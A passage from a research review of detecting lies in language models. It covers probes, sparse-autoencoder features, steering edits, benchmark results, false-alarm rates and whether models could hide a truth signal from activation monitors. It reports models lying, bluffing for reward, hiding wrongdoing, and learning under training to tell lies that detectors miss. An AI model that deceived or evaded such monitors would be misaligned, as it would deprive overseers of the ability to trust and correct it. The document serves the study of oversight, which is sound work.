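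Switching off the 12 heads was enough to disrupt instructed lying on short factual questions. This suggests that a model uses few components to carry out the instruction, but it is weak evidence about how the model represents truth. Switching off the truth neurons comes closer to testing that, but it is unclear whether the model lost information about truth or the ability to choose an answer letter.

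A small edit can have large side effects. Zeroing 37 neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on both TriviaQA and MMLU by more than seven points. ITI raised the truthful share of answers from 55.6% to 88.6% for Vicuna, another chat model based on LLaMA, but the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined measure by the truthful share shows that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. Scaling H-Neurons changed how readily models complied with requests, although the neurons had not been selected for that effect.

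Huan and colleagues measured side effects only for a different edit, a steering vector applied at six layers. Steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers under a lying prompt from 20% to 60% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 61.3% to 59.7%. Steering towards lying at half that strength lowered accuracy more, to 57.1%. No comparable figure exists for zeroing the 12 heads, so it is unknown whether that sparser edit has smaller side effects.

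Edits also weaken outside the setting that produced them. ITI's vectors from TruthfulQA, used unchanged on LLaMA-7B, raised multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are modest compared with the improvement on TruthfulQA. Edits to single facts generalize even less. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

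Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that general directions may be good enough for monitoring, while reliable steering needs specific ones. If so, an edit meant to prevent both factual errors and sycophantic lies would need a separate vector for each. Each vector would also need to be tested on the other kind of falsehood, in case it makes that kind more common.

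## What the findings mean for monitoring

A monitor reads a model's activations as the model runs and flags replies that look dishonest. If the same few units handled every kind of lie and nothing else, a detector reading those units would need few labelled examples and would keep working when the subject changed. If the signal were spread over many units along one shared direction, a detector would transfer just as well, but it would have to be a dense probe, with a weight for every coordinate. If each kind of lie has its own direction, a probe trained on one kind will miss others, and developers will need several probes or new training data for each setting.

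Transfer tests can therefore show whether different lies share a signal, but not how many components carry it. Sparsity also saves little computation. A dense linear probe on one layer of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B takes 5,120 multiplications per token, while the model itself takes about 24 billion. SAE features take more computation to read because the monitor has to run the SAE first. For Gemma-2-27B, computing 131,072 features from a residual stream with 4,608 dimensions takes about 604 million multiplications per token, roughly 2% of the model's own computation. TruthV, the strongest case for sparse components, can't monitor single replies because it only compares candidate answers.

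### An early success and a harder benchmark

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, using pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The detector scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across responses. With the threshold corrected, the share caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low, so the true false-alarm rate was above 1%.

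Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published the same year, tests detectors on lies that models tell for different reasons and about different things. Probes of this type performed close to chance in many of its settings, particularly where the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone.

### Seven probes on four kinds of lie

Moustafa and colleagues used four parts of Liars' Bench to find out what limits such probes. In each part, the label is whether the model is lying:

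- In Convincing Game, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In Gender Secret, a model trained to act on the user's gender denies knowing it.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity when the context is harmful, although it chose the right one elsewhere.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

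The main training data came from DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 fabrications, omissions and exaggerations that Cundy and Gleave built for other experiments. Moustafa and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples and trained probes at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, 20% and 66% of the way through the network. The table gives the AUROC at each depth.

| Test set and depth | Logistic regression | Difference of averages | Truth and polarity directions | Quadratic probe | INLP | Follow-up question | Trained within the dataset |
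|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game, earlier | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Convincing Game, later | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret, earlier | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret, later | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Harm choice, earlier | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
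| Harm choice, later | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Harm report, earlier | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Harm report, later | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The follow-up probe reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer filled in as "No". For the last column, a new probe is trained on the same activations from half of each test set and tested on the other half. Moustafa and colleagues treat its results as a ceiling.

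Domain-specific signals would produce a gap like the one between this column and the others. But a probe trained within a dataset can use any cue that separates its two classes, including the wording of a denial, so a score of 1.00 doesn't prove that the activations contain a signal specific to lying. Noisy labels could also lower the highest score a detector can reach on Harm-Pressure Choice. When Cooney and colleagues checked that dataset's samples from Llama-3.3-70B with another model, its labels differed from 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If all the labels that differed were wrong in the dataset, a perfect detector would score (1 + 0.66 − 0.13)/2, or about 0.77.

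Broader training data didn't help. Probes trained only on fabrications, only on exaggerations or only on omissions each did best on some test sets, and at the earlier depth the full mixture did worst on average. Ying and colleagues' joint probe did well in every domain it was tested on, but it had been trained on all of them. The mixture here covered three forms of lie but none of the four test situations.

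### Scores far below chance

The logistic probe's result of 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge shows a strong signal in the wrong direction. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.87, not far from the ceiling of 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications.

The probe may instead have learned to detect departures from expected behaviour. In DolusChat, an honest reply repeats information from the system prompt and a lie contradicts it, so a probe can succeed by detecting replies that go against the prompt. Denying hazardous knowledge is close to what safety training encourages, so such a probe would rank the honest replies, which admit that knowledge, as more deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues' results support this account. Their DolusChat probe, trained on Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.032 when right answers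 broke a formatting instruction and wrong ones obeyed it.

The sign also matters when comparing layers. On Harm-Pressure Choice, the logistic probe scored 0.64 at the earlier layer and 0.31 at the later one. Reversing the later score gives 0.69, so the later layer separates the classes slightly better. The ceiling also rises with depth, from 0.75 to 0.82. The signal therefore doesn't seem to fade, though its relation to the probe's direction changes. Moustafa and colleagues say the harm-pressure lies are easier to separate at the earlier layer, but this holds only for the unreversed scores.

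A developer can use a reversed score only if they know in advance which settings reverse it, and learning this requires labelled examples from each setting.

### Whether INLP shows a distributed signal

After iteratively removing linear directions, Moustafa and colleagues got nearly the same scores as with ordinary logistic regression. They interpret this as fitting a partly distributed signal better than one low-dimensional subspace.

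The comparison is of very little use for three of the four test sets, because the logistic probe scored between 0.13 and 0.64 on them and so had found hardly any transferable lie signal for INLP to remove. A score that stays at 0.14 after erasure doesn't show whether the original direction carried information about lying or about some other cue. Convincing Game is more useful because the original probe worked there, and AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 after erasure at the later depth.

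Even that small fall has several explanations. The signal could occupy many directions, or INLP could have removed the wrong ones, as it did in Jin and colleagues' example with correlated noise. Each probe's direction was also probably noisy, since the activations had 5,120 dimensions and came from only 1,000 responses. Moustafa and colleagues don't report how many directions they removed, or how well new probes could still detect lies in the training data. Comparing probes before and after erasure within Convincing Game would at least have tested whether the signal remained.

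The experiment therefore gives little evidence for or against a distributed signal. The transfer results give much stronger evidence that detectors depend on the kind of lie.

### Better training data for a single probe

A model can have a shared direction even when transfer is poor. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models. Half were true answers from a default assistant, and half were falsehoods from personas such as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist.

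Most of the earlier probes seemed to work when each lie came with a persona prompt and each truthful reply with an ordinary one, but a probe could identify those lies from the prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed the lie and the truthful reply after the same persona prompt. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, including the test in which correct answers break a formatting instruction.

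| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Right answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed honesty and dishonesty (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
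| The same, with another topic and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the end of the reply. Its training data includes yes/no questions with an instruction to always give the wrong answer. In those examples, the false answer follows the instruction and is also more likely, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth.

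This fits the view that a model represents truth and compliance along separate fixed directions, and that a probe can distinguish them only if its training data includes cases where they conflict. The earlier probes were linear too, so their failures don't show that the signal was too spread out for a linear detector.

The training data resembles the test that produced the perfect score, so the persona results are better evidence of transfer. The new probe scored at least 0.900 on them in all three models. But the questions concern well-known facts, and a probe for factual truth can't detect a misleading omission. There are probably other misleading cues too. On Gemma-4-31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the three tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but 0.171 when both replies followed the same persona prompt.

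### Lies that come from training

A developer could retrain the probe for each model instead of relying on transfer between models, but this wasn't enough when Cooney and colleagues tried it. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only replies in which the written reasoning showed that the model knew about the behaviour. This makes the lies easier to verify, although the reasoning may not reflect everything the model computes.

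They then trained new detectors on each model's activations or answer probabilities, still using lies about simple facts, and set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies that pass, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | Trained lies |
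|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

To find out why the probes did poorly on the trained models, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the prompt of a Qwen model that hadn't been trained to deny it. The Goldowsky-Dill-style probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it fails on this kind of denial whether the denial comes from training or a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, so training probably caused its lower accuracy on the trained models.

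The table also shows that a threshold can fail when the ranking still works. The Goldowsky-Dill-style probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it usually scored lies higher than honest replies. But if its false-alarm rate stayed near 1%, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the lies. Cavus and colleagues found the same problem when they moved H-Neuron classifiers between datasets.

On prompted lies, all the detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that lies learned in training also become easier to detect. A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to select those lies. Such a judge may not remain reliable. The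 UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do.

### Dense activations or SAE features

SAEs might make monitoring easier if they collected the signal into a few readable features. In Moustafa and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2-27B, the averages include the probes trained within each test set, which raises them considerably:

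| Test set | All seven probes: dense | All seven: SAE | Other six: dense | Other six: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gender Secret | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Harm choice | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Harm report | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Without the within-dataset probes, only Convincing Game is clearly above chance, so the two kinds of input score nearly the same mostly because both transferred badly. The within-dataset probes are a fairer test of what the SAE preserves. They scored 0.92 on Convincing Game with either input and between 0.61 and 0.79 on the other datasets, where the two inputs differed by no more than 0.03. The SAE kept most of the information but didn't make it easier to use.

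Choosing features by their labels works less well. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game where lying about one's faction was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatically generated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. Turning features up or down could stop Llama-3.3-70B from mentioning bananas, but doing this with more than 100 deception-related features didn't stop it from lying.

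These labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and a text can be about deception without being deceptive. A feature that activates on discussions of political lies need not activate when a player falsely says "I am a Snail". The result is evidence against using the labels to detect deception, but other features could still carry a sparse signal.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also examined unlabelled features on 149 prompts about insider trading and found that the overall pattern of activity differed between compliance and refusal. The most useful features in the smaller model concerned things like trade execution and quantity fields. These features could have separated prompts that led to a trade from those that didn't without representing honesty.

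Two other comparisons did find small sets of features. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks the two features in each layer that differ most between truthful and deceptive instructions, and finds nearly binary differences in them. The 43 features in the title of the forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* come from a test on 3,573 pairs of replies. Neither result shows that only those features carry the signal. The first comparison also varies the instructions and the second varies the content of the replies, so features that track those differences rather than honesty could also be selected. The number of significant features also depends on the number of pairs, because a larger sample makes smaller differences detectable.

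A detector built from many labelled features did much better on data like its training data. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) selected 1,598 SAE features with descriptions related to deception. They trained a logistic regression on each feature's maximum, minimum and mean over the reply, a total of 4,794 inputs, which is about as many as a dense probe has on a mid-sized model. The detector caught most lies even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% required a rate above 10%. Without a comparison with 1,598 random features, it is unclear how much selecting features by their descriptions helped.

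Anthropic already monitors a frontier model's activations at scale during reinforcement learning, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The card also covers cases where the model hid wrongdoing. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the card, describes a pipeline that uses SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. The pipeline samples training transcripts, flags those with activations at the 99th percentile, groups them and filters for worrying behaviour.

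A percentile threshold always selects the most extreme cases, whether or not any of them are deceptive. It is a sensible way to choose transcripts to inspect more closely, but it does not estimate how many lies it misses. The labels may mislead here too. In an example from *White-Box Interpretability*, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active on words like "dishonest" as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The feature flagged a suspicious episode, but it may have been responding to the vocabulary. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate activations into text, which could reduce the need to choose labelled features in advance.

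### What a high AUROC hides about false alarms

AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including many that would raise too many alarms. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or sorting email, under pressures like conflicting orders or broken files. They labelled a report deceptive if it misled the user about what the agent had seen or done, but not if it honestly admitted failure.

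The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.979 would mean catching about 71% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe caught far fewer, which suggests that a few of the other runs received very high scores. The small sample also makes the results uncertain. For example, 56.8% is 21 of 37 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 71%.

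Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate per turn but measured detection per run, and their runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a 2% rate per turn would flag 28% of honest runs. But if the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs, a detector that catches 56.8% of deceptive runs can flag at most about 5% of honest runs at the same threshold, so the false alarms must have been concentrated in fewer runs.

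Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Gemini models through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations rather than Gemini's. This lets outsiders monitor closed models, but the probe can only find signs of deception that are present in the transcript. The results don't show how Gemini represents its own lies.

For a monitor, the number of false alarms depends on how rare lies are. Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies, 100 of them lies, and that the probe's rates apply to single replies:

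| False-alarm rate | Lies caught | Honest replies flagged | Share of alarms that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 2% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

About one alarm in five would be real. That could be good enough for choosing which replies get a slower check, but not for blocking a reply or accusing a model of lying. Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction between a "weak hope" that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several and a "strong hope" that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope unachievable with current methods.

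Moustafa and colleagues left false-alarm rates to future work, but their other figures set a minimum. If a detector catches a share r of the lies at a false-alarm rate f, it catches at least that share at every higher rate. Its AUROC is therefore at least r(1 − f), which means

f ≥ 1 − AUROC/r

At the earlier depth, the logistic probe caught 96% of the lies in Harm-Pressure Choice with an AUROC of 0.64, so it also flagged at least a third of the honest answers. At the later depth, it caught 76% of the lies with an AUROC of 0.31, so it flagged at least 59% of the honest answers. Even on Convincing Game, where it caught 99% of the lies at the later depth, it flagged at least 15% of the honest replies.

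Moustafa and colleagues suggest training specialised probes for different contexts, with a gate that chooses among them. This would suit signals that differ between domains, but the gate would have to identify each context correctly, and a new kind of lie might have no suitable probe. Running all the probes at once avoids the need for a gate but adds false alarms. If five independent probes each have a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is 4.9%, so keeping it at 1% requires stricter thresholds.

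Zhang and colleagues combined the probe for false claims with separate probes for concealment and evasive wording, which added only two deceptive runs to the test. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe for false claims alone caught 21 of 37 deceptive runs, while the combined probes caught 14 of 39.

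## How easily a model could hide the signal

A lie detector works only while the signal stays in the place and form that the detector reads. It is tempting to think that a model could hide a sparse signal easily and a distributed one only with difficulty. The argument goes as follows:

1. To lie about something it knows, a model needs information about what is true.
2. That information shows up in the activations, and a detector reads it in one particular place and form.
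3. Changing a few units is easier than changing many.
4. The fewer units carry the signal, the more easily a model could lie undetected.

The first premise holds for deliberate lies, as Campbell and colleagues showed experimentally, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes. The third premise is the weak point, because we can't infer from the number of units what else depends on them or whether a new detector could find the signal elsewhere.

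### When a detector stops working

A failing detector doesn't mean that the information is gone. The information may have moved or changed form, or the detector's threshold may simply no longer fit. New probes on the same layer help to tell these cases apart:

| What happened in the layer | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores shifted | ranks well, but the threshold fails | works | works |
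| The signal moved to another direction | fails | works | works |
| The signal took a nonlinear form | fails | fails | works |
| The signal is gone | fails | fails | fails |

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses these tests and adds two more: reading a different layer, and giving the text to a different model. The second of these additions can catch bad behaviour, but it doesn't show what the original model represents.

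Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give an example of shifted scores in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. A "yes" without a proof earned a reward of b, and a "no" earned r only if the supporting work was valid. If the model's supporting work is valid with probability p, bluffing earns more on average when b is greater than pr. In ten runs the model learned to bluff, and it gave the honest answer on at most a fifth of the puzzles where the goal did not follow.

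A linear probe fitted before this training still separated the two kinds of puzzle afterward, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its old threshold, it classified 55% to 98% of the "no" puzzles as "yes", so anyone who looked only at its classifications would have thought the signal was gone.

Fel and colleagues found that signals can also move during training. They used probes to train unwanted behaviour out of language models, then checked whether the probes still worked. In one experiment, a model could solve an arithmetic puzzle honestly or open a file that the prompt told it not to read. When the probe's score only affected which attempts earned a reward, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90. When training could also adjust the activations directly to lower the score, balanced accuracy fell to 0.57. New linear probes still reached at least 0.97.

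The label there was rule-breaking, not honesty, and the model had almost stopped opening the file, so the probe's failure did not hide continued misbehaviour. Another experiment used a label closer to honesty, whether a model abandons its answer when the user objects. After the model was trained against this behaviour, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe was still perfect.

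A signal can take a nonlinear form, as in this small example. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let c be +1 or −1 at random, and let the activations be (c, ct). Neither coordinate alone predicts t, and no weighted sum of them does better than chance, but their product is always t. Fel and colleagues saw something similar in a vision model after they used LEACE to erase the background of bird photographs from one layer. A new linear probe scored only 0.59 at that layer, while a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. With a different training method, even a new nonlinear probe failed at the last layer, which suggests that the information was gone from that layer.

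A refitted probe can also fail where an existing one works. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B on 14 versions of the prompt for the game with allies and rivals, without changing the model's weights. Probes refitted for each version, using only ally trials, scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival trials. A single probe fitted on another version scored at least 0.875 on all 14. Jiang's refitting check therefore needs training data that includes cases where the truth and the expected answer differ, as von Klinski and colleagues' probe does.

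### One home or several copies

If one component holds the only copy of a truth signal, and both the model and the detector use it, deleting the signal would defeat the detector. But the model's answers to yes/no questions would then be no better than chance, so about half of its attempted lies would be true. If the layer holds two copies, as in Jiang's example, and the model and the detector use different ones, deleting the detector's copy would not affect the model's performance.

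| Copies | Change | Can the model still use the signal? | Original detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Delete it | no | fails | fails |
| One | Re-encode it and adapt the later layers | yes | fails | works |
| Two | Delete the detector's copy | yes | fails | works |
| Two | Delete both | no | fails | fails |

Redundancy makes a fixed detector easier to defeat, but it helps developers who can fit a new one. If the information exists in only one set of units, even a small one, a model that deletes it also loses the use of it. The nearest real example is the 12 attention heads that Huan and colleagues found, which Llama needed to lie on instruction. Deleting them would remove that ability along with the signal. H-Neurons look more like the redundant case, because most of those that Cavus and colleagues tested have close correlates that a new detector could probably use instead.

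Spreading a signal over many neurons doesn't protect a fixed detector either. In the hypothetical layer of 4,096 neurons, a change along one direction would be enough to defeat a linear probe.

How easily a model could hide the signal depends only partly on whether the signal is sparse or distributed. It matters more whether the model uses the copy that the detector reads, whether further training can adapt the layers that depend on that copy, and what other information shares its directions. It also matters whether developers have fresh, reliably labelled lies for fitting a new detector.

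Researchers know little about the first of these for real truth signals. Ying and colleagues suggest, based on their steering results, that the model may not use their general truth direction to produce truthful answers. If so, training could change that direction without much harm to the model's performance, unless the model uses it for something other than recalling facts.

Fel and colleagues' analysis of a two-layer linear model shows why a useful signal tends to return after deletion. They removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature, kept it removed and went on training. The feature's new encoding at first grows at a rate of about

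‖v‖β

where v is what remains of the output weights after the deletion and β is the weight that the best linear predictor gives the feature. If the feature doesn't help with the task, β is zero and nothing pushes the model to rebuild it. If it does help, the new encoding appears along a direction that the output already reads, where a new linear probe can find it.

A nonlinear code is harder to find, but the model must be able to decode it. Fel and colleagues found that in a small network with only a linear output, the feature survived in nonlinear form, but the model's accuracy fell to 0.50. Adding a nonlinear layer before the output let the model use the code, and accuracy stayed at about 0.80. A signal that influences a lie must therefore reach some layer that can decode it, and a monitor could also look there. But in a large model, that could be any of dozens of layers, and the signal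 may never return to a linear form.

### Signals that share directions

Hiding one signal can damage another if the two lie on the same axis. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this in small synthetic autoencoders, not language models. Each network compressed 16 input features into four numbers, then tried to reconstruct the features. In the main experiments, features A and B pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. Removing that axis hid B but more than doubled the reconstruction error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046.

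The network could avoid this drawback by suppressing B only at the output. With the encoder fixed, training reduced the AUROC of B's output from 0.853 to 0.504, but a linear probe on the four hidden numbers scored 0.867, so the network still represented B. Restoring the output's earlier bias, a single number, raised the output's AUROC to 0.820.

Samanta and colleagues then let the encoder change and trained only the other 15 outputs. Nothing in this training penalised B, yet the length of B's vector in the hidden layer fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, and a new linear probe scored 0.508. When they kept B at zero in the training inputs, its vector didn't change. B was independent of the other features, so it acted as noise in their reconstruction, and training reduced that noise. A nonlinear probe still scored 0.718, so some of the information remained. Adding a little noise to the hidden numbers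 lowered that score to 0.506.

The same process could weaken a truth signal that a language model doesn't use, without any pressure to hide it. But truth is related to the text that a model predicts, so the signal might help with prediction as well as interfere with it. The autoencoders show that such weakening is possible, but not that it happens to honesty-related signals.

### Training with a lie detector in the loop

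Training a model against a lie detector gives it an incentive to evade the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave trained models on their DolusChat data, with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a detected lie. The models became mostly honest if the detector caught over 90% of lies, if a strong penalty kept them close to an honest reference model, or if they learned from fixed pairs of replies. If they learned from their own replies and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, over 85% of their replies became deceptive.

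The rewards alone don't explain that result. If a detector catches a share q of lies whatever their wording, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

This exceeds the reward for honesty only when q is below one third. The models lied even when detection rates were much higher, so they must have learned to tell lies that the detector tended to miss.

Cundy and Gleave applied the detector to the original model's activations on the new replies, not to the trained model's own activations. The evasion they measured therefore came from the text, and it doesn't show that the trained model's internal signal changed. Many of the deceptive replies scored well above truthful ones but stayed below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them, with more false alarms.

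Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a better outcome in *Features as Rewards*, where they trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own hallucinations. Their reward probes also read the original model's activations. The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original, but only when other probes flagged doubtful claims for it to correct and a reward probe chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of that 58% reduction, 10 points came from the model hallucinating less in the first place. The rest came from the corrections, including their effect on the text that followed.

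If the probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can't earn reward by changing its own activations, but it can still write text that exploits the probe. When Fel and colleagues used this method to reduce harmful answers, the original probe still worked on the trained models, with an AUROC of 0.84 or 0.85. But with much longer training, the models drifted into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

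### Changes from training and deliberate concealment

Training caused the changes in all these experiments, and the model did not need to know about the detector or want to evade it. Fel and colleagues call this "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation" because the training algorithm simply makes whatever changes lower the loss.

Such changes don't always weaken the signal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a truth direction found in a base model still works after the model is trained to be an assistant. However, Ying and colleagues found that the same kind of training moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), training five models on wrong answers made honest and dishonest activations easier to tell apart, raising the best AUROC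 by 0.162 to 0.275. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have been detecting traces of the fine-tuning rather than a stronger honesty signal.

To hide the signal deliberately, a model would have to represent that something monitors its activations, have a goal that misleading the monitor would serve, and be able to change those activations while still giving its intended answer. These experiments do not show a model doing this. Fel and colleagues note that frontier models have already shown some forms of outward evasion, a category that covers acting on the monitoring tools or on the people who use them. Outward evasion is a different ability from controlling one's own activations.

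One way to look for deliberate concealment is to keep the weights fixed and compare prompts that do and don't mention a detector. Training then can't explain a difference between the two conditions. But any change of prompt alters the activations somewhat, and Jayabahu's refitted probes gave very different scores for prompts that had nothing to do with monitoring. The comparison would need a single frozen probe and control prompts that mention something equally unusual but give the model no reason to hide anything.
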